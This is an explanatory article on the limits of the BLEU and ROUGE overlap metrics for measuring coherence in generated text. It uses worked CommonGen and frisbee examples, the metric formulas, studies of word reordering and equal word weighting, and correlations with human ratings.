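# Why BLEU and ROUGE under-measure coherence in generated text, and how human performance ceilings are estimated

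## Judging generated text against human references

Natural language generation software writes in human languages: it translates, summarises documents, captions pictures and answers in conversation. To find out whether a new version writes better than the last, developers can ask readers to rate the output. Far more often, they use a program that scores the output by comparing it with texts people have written for the same task. The two best-known scores are BLEU, which IBM researchers published in 2002 for machine translation, and ROUGE, which Chin-Yew Lin published in 2004 for summaries. Both are overlap metrics, which count the word sequences two texts have in common.

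### Why a program does the scoring

*BLEU* (Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, 2002) proposed automatic evaluation because developers change a translation system daily, while a human evaluation can take weeks or months and requires labour that can't be reused on the next version. The paper offered BLEU as an "understudy" for skilled judges when developers need quick or frequent evaluations.

Careful human evaluation is still slow and expensive. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam, 2023) cites a protocol for checking the accuracy of generated texts in which each 300-word text took an annotator 20 to 30 minutes and cost about US$30. In *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?*, Hossain, Salvador and Karmaker (2026) had language models fill gaps in stories, and their two annotators needed an average of eight minutes per sample. At that rate, one person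 would need about 1,200 hours to rate a single model on all 9,142 gaps in the benchmark, and the study had 20 models to rate. The annotators read 300 samples, and the researchers used an LLM judge, a large language model instructed to rate the texts, for the full set.

BLEU and ROUGE also remain in use partly out of habit. Reiter (2026), in *NLG Evaluation*, recalls that by 2010 reviewers expected BLEU in a translation paper and ROUGE in a summarisation paper. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, surveyed 3,334 papers from 2020 to 2025 and found automatic metrics in about 95% of them. LLM judges rose from under 1% of papers before 2023 to 46% in 2025, while human evaluation fell from 51% to 43%, yet BLEU and ROUGE stayed in use. In a smaller survey of papers from 2023, Schmidtová, Mahamood and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Metrics in Natural Language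 Generation*, found no stated reason for using 77% of the metrics they recorded.

### One input, many good outputs

An overlap metric compares a candidate with one or more references. The candidate is the text under evaluation, whether a system or a person wrote it. A reference is a text that a person wrote for the same input. BLEU is based on the premise that a machine translation is better the closer it is to a professional human translation.

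Judging text against a human reference is difficult because two good texts can be worded differently. Papineni and colleagues print three human translations of one Chinese sentence about the army's obedience to the Party. In the first, the military "will forever heed Party commands". The second has the forces "always being under the command of the Party", and the third describes a guide for the army "always to heed the directions of the party". All three are acceptable, and another translator would probably have worded the sentence differently again.

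Translation is fairly constrained because the source sentence fixes the meaning. A summary writer also has to decide what to leave out, and a conversation can continue in several sensible ways, which is why Celikyilmaz, Clark and Gao (2020), in *Evaluation of Text Generation*, call many generation tasks open-ended. Gehrmann and colleagues argue that a limited number of references cannot capture so many possible outputs, and that the comparison becomes less reliable as tasks become more open-ended. Reiter adds a newer objection, that language models now sometimes write as well as people or better, and that closeness to the human text is no longer a sensible measure of quality where a reader expects the output to be better than that text.

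### CommonGen, the running example

*CommonGen* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) makes these problems easy to see with a small task. A system is given a concept-set, an unordered list of three to five everyday nouns and verbs, and must write one simple sentence that uses all of them to describe a common scene. It may inflect the words, so "throws" counts for *throw*. The dataset has 35,141 concept-sets. The paper reports 77,449 sentences, but its counts for the training, development and test portions add up to 79,051.

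The authors drew the concept-sets from words that occur together in existing captions of images and videos, because random words, such as *apple*, *fold*, *rope*, would often make the task unreasonable. For training, the captions serve as the human sentences. Language models might already have been trained on those captions, so for the development and test portions the authors paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to write new sentences. At least three workers wrote a sentence for each concept-set, together with a note on the commonsense facts behind it. The authors screened for workers who left out required words, wrote improbable English or gave very short notes, then removed the bad ones and reopened their slots. They accepted 1,492 workers and disqualified 171. Some weak sentences still remained, including this published reference: "The man clean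 the window on the ladder stand by using squeegee."

The 1,497 test items have an average of 5.11 references each. The authors settled on about five after finding that the similarity among an item's references levelled off at that number. This suggests that the references' general spread has stopped changing, but it does not establish that five sentences cover the plausible scenes, and they can hardly do so for a task this open.

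The best-known CommonGen item has the words *dog*, *frisbee*, *catch* and *throw*. The table shows two of the human sentences alongside the output of four language models fine-tuned on CommonGen.

| Writer | Sentence | Required words missing |
|---|---|---|
| Person | A dog leaps to catch a thrown frisbee. | none |
| Person | The dog catches the frisbee when the boy throws it. | none |
| GPT-2 | A dog throws a frisbee at a football player. | *catch* |
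| UniLM | Two dogs are throwing frisbees at each other. | *catch* |
| BART | A dog throws a frisbee and a dog catches it. | none |
| T5 | dog catches a frisbee and throws it to a dog | none |

These machine sentences date from 2020 and don't show how current models write. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2025), in *Revisiting Compositional Generalization Capability of Large Language Models Considering Instruction Following Ability*, tested 36 later models on a subset of CommonGen, and the best used about 99% of the required words. Researchers still use the task. In *Synthetic Data Generation for Training Diversified Commonsense Reasoning Models* (2026), an LLM judge compares a model's sentence with a human reference and picks the one that describes the more natural and common scene. The old failures are still useful for testing metrics because any reader can see what is wrong with them.

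### N-grams, precision and recall

An n-gram is a run of *n* consecutive words. For example, "a dog leaps" contains two bigrams (2-grams), "a dog" and "dog leaps". Precision is the share of the candidate's n-grams that also occur in the reference, and recall is the share of the reference's n-grams that also occur in the candidate. Papineni (2002), in *Machine Translation Evaluation*, describes borrowing both ideas from information retrieval, the study of search.

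In the table's example, counting word matches ranks GPT-2's sentence, in which a dog throws a frisbee at a football player, above a human sentence describing an ordinary scene. With the first human sentence as the only reference, four of the nine words in GPT-2's sentence match: "dog", "frisbee" and two of its three "a"s, since the reference contains only two. Precision is therefore 4/9, and recall is 4/8 because the reference has eight words. The second human sentence has ten words, and only "dog" and "frisbee" match, because a literal comparison treats "catches" and "catch" as different words. Its precision is 2/10 and its recall 2/8. Bigrams give the same order, since GPT-2's sentence shares "a dog" with the reference and the second human sentence shares no bigrams with it.

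Scoring a sentence against a single reference is a harsh test, so researchers use several references where they have them. More references help precision because a candidate has more chances to match, but they create a problem for recall. Papineni and colleagues imagine three references, "I always do", "I invariably do" and "I perpetually do". The candidate "I always invariably perpetually do" contains every word of all three, so its recall is perfect, but it is plainly worse than any of them. BLEU therefore uses precision and a separate penalty for short output, whereas the basic form of ROUGE, which was made for summaries, measures recall.

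### Coherence within and across sentences

GPT-2's sentence lacks coherence, which within a sentence means that the parts make up one plausible situation. A sentence can be grammatical and still incoherent, like "A man gives a massage to a table", another of the 2020 outputs. Using the right words doesn't guarantee coherence either. BART's sentence in the table contains all four concepts but has the wrong party doing the throwing.

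Across sentences, coherence means that each sentence follows sensibly from the others. In "The dog caught the frisbee in its teeth. The frisbee had never left the shop," each sentence is fine alone, but they make no sense together. CommonGen asks for a single sentence, so it can only test coherence within a sentence. Hossain and colleagues tested coherence across sentences by removing one to three consecutive sentences from a narrative and having a model write the missing part. Raters judged on a five-point scale how smoothly the new text joined the text before and after it. They separately rated its fluency and whether it kept the story's timeline, characters and causes consistent.

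The two annotators reached a Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) of 0.717 for the smoothness of the join but only 0.490 for consistency with the whole story. Human ratings of coherence are therefore somewhat noisy, and noisier when the judgement depends on more text.

### Agreement with ratings, by system and by segment

Researchers test whether a metric tracks human ratings by computing the correlation between the two, which ranges from 1 (they rise and fall together) through 0 (no relation) to −1 (they move in opposite directions). The result depends heavily on what they correlate. Gao, Hu and colleagues (2024) formally define the options in *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation*. Suppose *N* systems each write an output for the same *M* inputs. Let $x_{ij}$ be the metric's score for system *i* on input *j*, $z_{ij}$ the human rating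 of the same output, and *c* any standard correlation coefficient.

System-level correlation first averages over the inputs, so that each system has one metric score and one human rating, and then compares the two lists:

$$C_{\text{system}} = c\big((\bar{x}_1,\dots,\bar{x}_N),\,(\bar{z}_1,\dots,\bar{z}_N)\big), \qquad \bar{x}_i = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} x_{ij}$$

with $\bar{z}_i$ the same average of the human ratings. Segment-level correlation works on single outputs. In one common version, the researcher compares the systems' outputs for each input separately and averages the results:

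$$C_{\text{segment}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} c\big((x_{1j},\dots,x_{Nj}),\,(z_{1j},\dots,z_{Nj})\big)$$

Other versions of the correlation pool all the outputs, or compare one system's outputs across inputs. Gao and colleagues found that this choice changes which metrics appear to be best, so a claim that a metric "correlates with human judgement" means little without the level at which the correlation was calculated.

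A metric can agree well with human judgement when it scores whole systems but poorly when it scores individual segments. Papineni and colleagues explain in a footnote that a system that writes "East Asian economy" scores poorly on longer n-grams if every reference happens to read "economy of East Asia". Such mismatches affect all systems and largely cancel out over a whole test set. They therefore claimed that BLEU agrees with human judgement only for averages over a test set, and *The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025) reviews later studies in which metrics again did better at the system level. However, system-level figures often rest on only a few systems or a few dozen. The segment level also matters a good deal for coherence, because people read text sentence by sentence and an average can hide an absurd one.

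### Image captions, and two separate questions

The other main setting is image captioning, where the input is a photograph and the output is a sentence about it. In *Microsoft COCO Captions* (2015), Chen, Fang and colleagues describe a collection of over a million captions, with five references for every image and 40 for each of 5,000 test images. They gathered the larger sets because many metrics agree better with human judgement when they have more references. They asked crowd workers to describe the important parts of the scene in at least eight words, and to leave out unimportant details and anything that might have happened before or after. A photograph also shows who throws and who catches, while a list of four words leaves this open. References for one image should therefore share more content than references for one concept-set, so a metric that works on captions may not work as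 well on CommonGen.

Chen and colleagues estimated human performance by collecting one further caption for each test image and scoring it as though a machine had written it. This shows where human writing falls on a metric's scale, but not whether the metric measures coherence. That depends on how it scores sensible and senseless texts. Researchers can calculate a human average for any metric, even a count of letters, which would tell them nothing about coherence. A metric that tracked coherence well would still need a human score for comparison, because there is no obvious overlap score that a good text should reach. For example, the ordinary sentence about the boy and his dog had a precision of 2/10 against another person's sentence for the same four words.

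## What BLEU and ROUGE count, and what the counts leave out

BLEU builds on precision and ROUGE on recall, and each adds steps that affect which texts score well. In a new example to illustrate these steps, the reference is "a man throws a frisbee and his dog catches it". The candidate uses the same words but swaps the two roles, giving "a dog throws a frisbee and his man catches it". The candidate is grammatical but describes a scene no one would expect to see.

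### Computing BLEU

Repeating a common word can easily inflate plain precision. In an example from Papineni and colleagues, the candidate is "the" repeated seven times and the reference is "The cat is on the mat". All seven words occur in the reference, so plain precision is perfect. BLEU therefore clips each n-gram's count at the number of times it occurs in the reference. "The" occurs twice, so the clipped precision is 2/7. With several references, the limit for each n-gram is its highest count in any one of them.

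A BLEU program calculates clipped precision four times, for single words, bigrams, trigrams (three words) and 4-grams. For a test set, it adds up the matches in all the candidates and divides by the total number of n-grams they contain:

$$p_n = \frac{\sum_{C}\sum_{g \in C}\text{Count}_{\text{clip}}(g)}{\sum_{C}\sum_{g \in C}\text{Count}(g)}$$

Here *C* runs over the candidates and *g* over the different *n*-grams in each. The role-swapped sentence has all ten words of the reference, so $p_1$ is 10/10. Five of its nine bigrams match ("throws a", "a frisbee", "frisbee and", "and his", and "catches it"), as do three of its eight trigrams and two of its seven 4-grams.

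Precision usually falls steeply as the n-grams get longer, and in an ordinary average the single-word figure would swamp the others. Papineni and colleagues chose the geometric mean, which multiplies the four precisions and takes the fourth root:

$$\left(\tfrac{10}{10}\times\tfrac{5}{9}\times\tfrac{3}{8}\times\tfrac{2}{7}\right)^{1/4} \approx 0.49$$

"BLEU: a Method for Automatic Evaluation of Machine Translation" treats matching single words as a sign that a translation has the right content and longer matches as a sign that it is fluent, but coherence is a separate property from both.

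The last step deals with short output. The fragment "throws a frisbee and his" has perfect precision at all four lengths, because it is cut straight from the reference. BLEU multiplies the geometric mean by a brevity penalty, *BP*, which depends on the total length of the candidates, *c*, and of the references, *r*:

$$BP = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } c > r\\ e^{\,1-r/c} & \text{if } c \le r\end{cases} \qquad\qquad \text{BLEU} = BP \cdot \exp\!\left(\sum_{n=1}^{4}\tfrac{1}{4}\log p_n\right)$$

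The fragment has five words against the reference's ten, so its penalty is $e^{-1}$ and its score is 0.37. If an input has several references, *r* is the length of the one closest in length to the candidate. Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn, in *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research* (2006), call the penalty a stop-gap for the missing recall. It lowers the scores of short candidates, but a candidate of the right length can still replace the most important part of the reference with something else.

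BLEU ranges from 0 to 1, although many papers multiply it by 100. The role-swapped sentence is as long as the reference, so it gets no brevity penalty. Its final score is 0.49, or 49 on the 100-point scale.

### ROUGE-N and ROUGE-L

Lin, in *ROUGE* (2004), adapted n-gram counting to summaries. ROUGE-N is n-gram recall, so its denominator counts the n-grams in the references, *S*:

$$\text{ROUGE-}N = \frac{\sum_{S}\sum_{g \in S}\text{Count}_{\text{match}}(g)}{\sum_{S}\sum_{g \in S}\text{Count}(g)}$$

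ROUGE-1 counts single words and ROUGE-2 counts bigrams. As written, the formula pools all the references, so an n-gram that several people used carries more weight. But for multiple references, Lin recommends comparing the candidate with each one separately and keeping the highest score. The original software also leaves out one reference at a time and averages the results, which allows human summaries to be scored the same way.

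ROUGE-L uses the longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. For a reference *X* of *m* words and a candidate *Y* of *n* words:

$$R = \frac{\text{LCS}(X,Y)}{m},\qquad P = \frac{\text{LCS}(X,Y)}{n},\qquad F = \frac{(1+\beta^2)RP}{R+\beta^2P}$$

β sets how much recall counts relative to precision. For the Document Understanding Conference, an American evaluation of summarisation systems, Lin set it so high that only recall mattered. Later papers often set β to 1, which weights the two equally and gives the F1 score. They also report F1 for ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2.

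Lin used a role reversal to argue for ROUGE-L. The reference is "police killed the gunman", and the candidates are "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police". Each candidate shares one bigram with the reference, "the gunman", so they tie on ROUGE-2. ROUGE-L gives 0.75 to the sensible sentence and 0.5 to the reversed one. Lin takes this as evidence that ROUGE-L can work reliably on single sentences.

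The example depends heavily on its length, because a reversal in a four-word sentence puts half the words out of sequence. For the role-swapped frisbee sentence, the longest common subsequence is "a throws a frisbee and his catches it", which has eight of the ten words, so ROUGE-L is 0.8. Lin also proposed ROUGE-S, which counts every pair of words that occurs in the same order in both texts, however far apart. It separates the police sentences more sharply, scoring the sensible one 0.5 and the reversed one 0.167. But the role-swapped frisbee sentence still shares 34 of the reference's 45 pairs and scores 0.76.

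### Absurd matches and sensible mismatches

The table sets the role-swapped sentence beside three other candidates for the same reference. The ROUGE figures are F1 scores.

| Candidate | BLEU | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a dog throws a frisbee and his man catches it | 0.49 | 1.00 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| a guy throws a frisbee and his puppy catches it | 0.47 | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
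| catches it man dog a throws a frisbee and his | 0.49 | 1.00 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| the dog leaps to catch a frisbee thrown by its owner | 0.00 | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.19 |

The last sentence describes the same event as the reference well, but it has the lowest score in every column. It shares three words with the reference ("dog", "a" and "frisbee") and one bigram ("a frisbee"). It has no matching trigrams, and a geometric mean is zero if any of its terms is zero. The documentation for *BLEU Score* in NLTK, a Python toolkit for processing language, confirms that the result is 0 however good the other precisions are.

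Researchers who score single sentences usually avoid the zero by smoothing, which adds a small amount to the counts. For example, adding one to the numerator and denominator of each precision from bigrams upwards raises the sensible sentence's score to 0.15 and the role-swapped sentence's score to 0.56, so the role-swapped sentence still scores higher.

The second row of the table shows the problem with paraphrase. Replacing "man" with "guy" and "dog" with "puppy" barely changes the meaning, while swapping "man" and "dog" makes the sentence absurd. Both edits break the same bigrams, trigrams and 4-grams, but the synonyms also lose two single-word matches. BLEU therefore scores the synonym version slightly below the swapped one, ROUGE-1 scores it well below, and ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L score the two equally.

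Some versions of ROUGE, including one Lin tested, reduce words to their stems before comparing them. Stemming would match "catch" with "catches" and raise the sensible sentence's ROUGE-1 from 0.29 to 0.38, but it wouldn't match "thrown by its owner" with "a man throws".

Adding references is the usual remedy, and it helps. Suppose we add the first human sentence in the CommonGen table, "A dog leaps to catch a thrown frisbee", to the reference set. Seven of the sensible sentence's 11 words and two of its eight 4-grams now match, which raises its BLEU score from 0 to 0.40. The role-swapped sentence's score also rises, to 0.52, because both it and the new reference begin with "a dog". Each further reference gives every candidate more n-grams to match, including the absurd candidates.

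Translation has real cases of the same kind. *ACES* (2022), a collection of test cases for translation metrics, includes a French sentence about a person who spoke in Toronto in 1924, Oslo in 1932 and Zurich in 1936. An incorrect translation swaps the years for Oslo and Zurich. Ignoring capitals and punctuation, it has the same 21 words as the reference, so its ROUGE-1 is 1.0. The correct translation says "guest speaker" instead of the reference's "invited spokesman" and lists the years together, then the cities. It shares 12 of its 18 words with the reference.

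### Four-word windows and movable pieces

BLEU compares n-grams of at most four words, so it detects a misplaced word only through the words nearest to it. A wrong word in the middle of a sentence breaks two bigrams, three trigrams and four 4-grams, whether the sentence has ten words or forty. In a 40-word sentence, swapping two words that are well apart and away from the ends leaves BLEU at about 0.88, close to the 1.0 of a perfect copy, even if the swap changes who did what.

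BLEU also ignores where in the sentence a matching n-gram occurs. Papineni and colleagues wanted it to tolerate legitimate differences in phrase order, but Callison-Burch and colleagues showed how much else this permits. They cut a candidate wherever two neighbouring words fail to form a bigram from the references. Rearranging the pieces can't lose a match, because any longer matching n-gram is made of matching bigrams and therefore lies inside one piece. If the candidate has *k* words and *b* matching bigrams, there are *k* − *b* pieces, and the number of possible orders is

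$$(k-b)!$$

Their example is a machine translation from a 2005 evaluation, about a prisoner who "appeared calm when he was taken to the American plane". It has 18 words, counting punctuation, and 10 matching bigrams, so there are 8! = 40,320 orders that score at least as well. One of them begins "which will he was, when taken appeared calm" and gets the same score. For some translations in the same evaluation, the number of such orders exceeded $10^{73}$.

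The role-swapped frisbee sentence can be split into five pieces: "a", "dog", "throws a frisbee and his", "man" and "catches it". These can be arranged in 120 orders, all with a BLEU score of at least 0.49. One order is the reference itself, which scores 1. Another is the word salad in the third row of the table, which has the same BLEU score as the role-swapped sentence. Its ROUGE-L score is lower, 0.6 rather than 0.8, because ROUGE-L only counts words that appear in the same order as in the reference.

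Callison-Burch and colleagues also found that some of a candidate's words can change without affecting its score. Words that match nothing in the references earn no credit, so any other non-matching words could replace them. In their example, "black" and "helicopters" could replace "when" and "taken". A candidate can also take n-grams from different references without combining them sensibly. Their example of this strings together "was being led to the", "calm as he was", "would take", "carry him" and other fragments, and gets the same score as the original translation. It contains both "take" and "carry", although these are two translators' renderings of a single word in the source.

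They accept that this is a theoretical point and that the number of orders shrinks as a translation gets closer to a reference. Developers have no good reason to submit scrambled text, and current language models rarely produce it by accident. But the number of orders depends on closeness to the references, not on quality, so BLEU also places few constraints on the word order of a well-written sentence whose wording differs from theirs.

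Because BLEU registers word order only through adjacent words, its score can also misrepresent how far a sentence is out of order. *A Survey of Word Reordering in Statistical Machine Translation* (2015) repeats an example by Birch, Osborne and Blunsom in which swapping two adjacent words lowers the score more than exchanging the two halves of a sentence. The same happens with the frisbee reference. "A man throws a and frisbee his dog catches it" swaps two adjacent words and scores 0.56. "And his dog catches it a man throws a frisbee" moves every word but scores 0.79, because it creates only one new pair of adjacent words.

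### The same weight for every word

A reader of a caption cares more about "dog" than about "a". Callison-Burch and colleagues object that BLEU weights all words equally, so omitting a content word lowers the score no more than omitting a function word. ROUGE-N and ROUGE-L also weight all words equally, although Lin also tried removing very common words. Removing them wouldn't help detect the role swap, since "man", "throws", "frisbee", "dog" and "catches" would all still match.

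Caglayan, Madhyastha and Specia (2020), in *Curious Case of Language Generation Evaluation Metrics*, measured the effect on COCO, the image caption collection. They treated one set of human captions as if a system had generated it and scored it against the other four captions for each image. Then they replaced every occurrence of a chosen word with an unknown-word marker and computed the scores again. BLEU and ROUGE-L scores here are on a scale of 0 to 100.

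| Words replaced | Share of all words | BLEU | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0% | 19.95 | 47.4 |
| "people" | 0.61% | 19.53 | 47.0 |
| "standing" | 0.88% | 19.45 | 47.0 |
| "man" | 1.21% | 19.11 | 46.6 |
| "a" | 16.7% | 9.20 | 34.8 |
| random content words | 16.7% | 13.63 | 41.7 |

Replacing "people" lowers BLEU by 0.42 points, which a developer could easily overlook, whereas replacing "a" removes more than half the score. The gap is this large because "a" is about 27 times as common as "people". For each 1% of the words replaced, BLEU falls by almost the same amount, roughly 0.69 points for "people" and 0.64 for "a", as one would expect from a metric that weights words equally.

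The last row shows a more serious problem. Replacing random content words lowers the score by 6.32 points, while replacing the same number of "a"s lowers it by 10.75, even though captions without their content words are far less useful to a reader than captions without their articles. This is probably because nearly every caption contains an "a" to match, while people choose different nouns and verbs, so many of the content words had no match before they were replaced.

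In another test, Caglayan and colleagues changed every "woman" in the captions to "man", and BLEU fell only from 19.96 to 19.63. Replacing all words that occur fewer than 30 times in the training data, 1.44% of the total, left BLEU at 19.80. A system that always got the unusual object in a picture right would therefore have almost the same BLEU score as one that always got it wrong.

Equal weights also let stock phrases score well. Caglayan and colleagues searched each dataset's training sentences for the one that would get the highest BLEU if a system gave it as the answer to every test item. On MSVD, a set of short videos, that sentence was "A man is playing". It scored 30.6 BLEU and 59.7 ROUGE-L, while a strong captioning model scored 47.9 and 71.5. The sentences they found this way almost never occurred among the test references, so the scores came from matching fragments such as "a man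 is".

MSVD is unusually favourable to this trick. Each video has up to 41 captions, which give a common phrase many chances to match and probably often include one short enough to spare a four-word answer most of the brevity penalty. On COCO, which has five references per image, the best fixed sentence, "A pizza is sitting on top of a table", scored only 9.1, against 34.4 for a good model. In a set of everyday conversations, "Where do you want to go?" scored 3.8 against 6.2 for the best system, but even that system's output shared little with the references.

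On a set of Japanese image captions, a single sentence repeated for every image scored higher on BLEU than a working captioning system. The sentence, which Caglayan and colleagues translate as "A person who is skiing stands", scored 16.3 across the test set. The earlier system, which wrote English captions and machine-translated them into Japanese, scored 12.7. CIDEr, a caption metric that gives less weight to common phrases, reverses the order, with 0.32 for the system and 0.08 for the repeated sentence. On the videos, "A man is playing" also gets a CIDEr score of only 0.15, against 0.78 for the strong model.

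### Sentences in the wrong order

The counts miss even more of the coherence between sentences than within them, because reordering sentences changes only the n-grams that span a sentence boundary.

If the sentences of a text with five 20-word sentences are shuffled and the result is scored against the original, ROUGE-1 is 1.0 because all 100 words are still there. Only four of the original's 99 bigrams cross from one sentence to the next, so shuffling can change at most four, and ROUGE-2 stays at or above 95/99, or about 0.96. BLEU can drop slightly further because it also counts longer n-grams, which cross sentence boundaries more often. Up to eight of the 98 trigrams and 12 of the 97 4-grams can change, but BLEU still can't fall below about 0.94.

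A reader may find such a text very hard to follow. *OrderSum* (Kwon and Lee, 2025) gives an example from summarisation. The first sentence describes a precise new cancer treatment, and the second adds the caveat that the team has tested it only on animals. The third begins "Despite this" and reports a rush of investment. If the last two sentences are swapped, investors put in their money despite the treatment's promise, which makes no sense.

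The exchange changes the ROUGE-L score in some versions but not others. For summaries of several sentences, Lin takes each reference sentence, finds its longest common subsequence with every candidate sentence, and pools the matched words. Suppose a reference sentence has five words, and one candidate sentence matches the first and second while another matches the first, third and fifth. The pool contains four different words, so the score for that reference sentence is 4/5. The order of the candidate sentences doesn't affect the score, so a shuffled copy still scores 1.0. Kwon and Lee made ROUGE-L sensitive to sentence order by treating each summary as one continuous text. Completely reversing the sentence order of the five-sentence text could then lower the score to about 0.2.

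Real references are worded differently from the candidate, so shuffling the candidate destroys fewer matches. *SNaC* (2022), a study of coherence errors in summaries of stories, tested this on book summaries written by a 175-billion-parameter OpenAI model. The researchers damaged the summaries in three ways: shuffling all the sentences, repeating a random half of them, or keeping only the names and adding the 200 most common bigrams (such as "of the" and "that he"). For comparison, they also scored another human summary of each book.

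| Text scored | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's summaries | 41.9 | 11.0 | 17.1 |
| Shuffled | 41.9 | 11.0 | 15.6 |
| Half the sentences repeated | 44.7 | 10.6 | 17.2 |
| Names and common bigrams | 42.8 | 10.1 | 16.3 |
| Human summaries | 45.8 | 12.5 | 17.9 |

Shuffling the sentences didn't change ROUGE-1 or ROUGE-2. *SNaC* concludes that shuffling and repetition don't hurt ROUGE, which is a little too strong because shuffling lowered ROUGE-L by 1.5 points, about twice the gap between the model's summaries and the human ones. However, ROUGE-L rose slightly when half the sentences appeared twice. The strings of names and bigrams, which aren't sentences, had a higher ROUGE-1 than the summaries the names came from.

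Newer metrics don't necessarily do better. In *Coherence-Aware Distributional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text Generation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested several that use neural-network representations to compare a collection of generated texts with a collection of human ones. They damaged passages in nine ways, including shuffling sentences and reversing cause and effect, and checked whether the damage changed a metric's score more than a harmless paraphrase did. One metric based on sentence representations gave shuffled and paraphrased passages the same score. Another, MAUVE, changed by almost the same amount for contradictions and paraphrases when used with GPT-2 representations.

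Liu and colleagues attribute these failures mainly to the representation, because if it has lost the difference between two texts, no formula for comparing them can recover it. Their metric uses representations from a larger language model, prompted to consider coherence, and it distinguished all nine kinds of damage from paraphrase. They didn't test BLEU or ROUGE, but the same explanation applies to both. ROUGE-1 reduces a text to a list of words and BLEU reduces it to lists of short word sequences, so averaging the matches differently wouldn't recover the order of the sentences.

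### The defence from corpus scores

BLEU's defenders can reply that many of these examples score single sentences, while Papineni and colleagues vouched only for test-set averages, where chance mismatches largely cancel out. This is a good answer to the zero for the sensible frisbee sentence, because a corpus score pools its n-gram counts with those of other sentences, which supply the missing trigram and 4-gram matches. The scrambled translations are also a weak argument against BLEU as a tool for developers, because a system that produced such text would match fewer long n-grams than a competent rival.

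Averaging can cancel only differences that affect the systems equally. If one system tends to paraphrase and another to reproduce common phrases from the training data, the difference recurs throughout the test set and remains in the average. Averaging also makes rare but serious errors hard to see. A system might reproduce its references exactly, except for swapping the roles in one sentence out of fifty. If all the sentences are like the frisbee one, its BLEU score falls from 1 to 0.99.

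The defence doesn't cover the tests by Caglayan and colleagues, because they used corpus scores. When they changed "woman" to "man" throughout a test set of 5,000 images, BLEU barely moved. The fixed Japanese sentence also outscored a real captioning system over a whole test set. That sentence came from a deliberate search for a high BLEU score, so it doesn't show that ordinary comparisons often go wrong, but averaging over the test set didn't prevent the result.

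Callison-Burch and colleagues found a real example of BLEU disagreeing with human judges. In a 2005 evaluation of Arabic-to-English translation, the entry that the judges ranked first came sixth under BLEU. In one of its sentences, Iran's foreign minister "will not attend" a conference because Jordan's king had accused Iran of "interfering" in Iraq. A reference translation uses "would boycott" and "meddling", and BLEU gives no credit for either paraphrase. A competing system's version omits the boycott and garbles the accusation, but it matches slightly more single words and bigrams, the same number of trigrams and slightly fewer 4-grams. The judges gave the first version 5 and 4 out of 5 for how much of the meaning it conveyed, and the second 3 and 2.

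The top-ranked entry was unusual because English speakers had chosen among automatic translations of each phrase and edited the result. The other six entries were fully automatic systems of one type, trained on the same texts, and most had been tuned to raise their BLEU scores. Callison-Burch and colleagues suggest that BLEU may be valid only for comparing sufficiently similar systems. The corpus defence is therefore strongest when a developer compares two versions of one translation system, the daily task Papineni and colleagues had in mind. It is much weaker when the translations compared come from sources that tend to word things differently, as a person and a program usually do.

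## How well overlap scores track human ratings of coherence

Invented examples and deliberately corrupted texts show that BLEU and ROUGE can give high scores to incoherent text, but not how often they mislead someone comparing real systems. Correlations with human ratings of real output are better evidence of that, but they depend on what the raters judged. A metric may correlate with overall ratings because it is sensitive to missing facts or garbled grammar, and still be a poor measure of coherence. Few studies have asked raters about coherence separately, and two of the best-known older studies did not.

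### Reading a correlation

Most studies report one of three coefficients. Pearson's *r* measures how nearly the scores and ratings fall on a straight line, Spearman's ρ does the same with ranks instead of values, and Kendall's τ counts pairs. If the metric and the raters put *C* pairs of systems in the same order and *D* pairs in opposite orders, and there are no ties, then

$$\tau = \frac{C-D}{C+D}$$

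The metric and human raters therefore put $(1+\tau)/2$ of pairs in the same order. A τ of 0.25 means they agree on 62.5% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance.

A good correlation on one dataset may not carry over to another. According to *The illusion of a perfect metric*, BLEU's designers first checked it on Chinese-to-English translation and ROUGE's designer on news summaries from 2001 to 2003, both at the system level. Later studies of ROUGE differ on which version is best. ROUGE-1 did worst and ROUGE-4 did best on one set of news summaries, but ROUGE-1 did best in a study of other data.

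### Weather forecasts and restaurant descriptions

An early test outside translation and summarisation used wind forecasts written for offshore oil rigs in a clipped style ("SSW 16-20 gradually backing SSE"). *An Investigation into the Validity of Some Metrics* (Reiter and Belz, 2009) reports two experiments. In the second, 14 experienced forecast readers separately rated the clarity and accuracy of texts from six generators and from human forecasters. Three meteorologists wrote the references.

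Reiter and Belz found that BLEU had a correlation of 0.58 with human ratings of clarity and −0.28 with ratings of accuracy. ROUGE-2 had correlations of 0.40 and −0.38. When they kept only the five sources that described the same content, BLEU's correlation with clarity rose to 0.86. They concluded that such metrics may be useful, with caution, for judging language quality but not content.

These correlations rest on at most seven data points, and Reiter and Belz acknowledge that none would be significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. The readers gave a generator called SumTime the highest marks for both clarity and accuracy, ahead of the human forecasters, but BLEU ranked it fifth of seven. Reiter and Belz point out that comparing a text with references measures how closely it matches what writers do, which isn't always what suits readers best.

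Clarity is related to coherence, but the forecasts have no real structure above the sentence. The experiment therefore can't show whether a badly ordered text would get a lower BLEU or ROUGE score.

Novikova, Dušek and colleagues (2017), in *Why We Need New Evaluation Metrics for NLG*, tested how well 21 metrics matched human ratings of individual outputs. Three systems generated 2,460 short utterances from structured data about restaurants and hotels, and three crowd workers rated each utterance for informativeness, naturalness and quality (defined as grammar and fluency). For each combination of system, dataset and rating question, the best word-based metric had an absolute Spearman correlation with the ratings of only 0.09 to 0.30.

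The researchers also checked whether each metric ranked two outputs for the same input as the raters did, counting ties as a third possible result. The metrics matched the raters' ranking 31% to 50% of the time, while random scores matched it 25% to 45% of the time.

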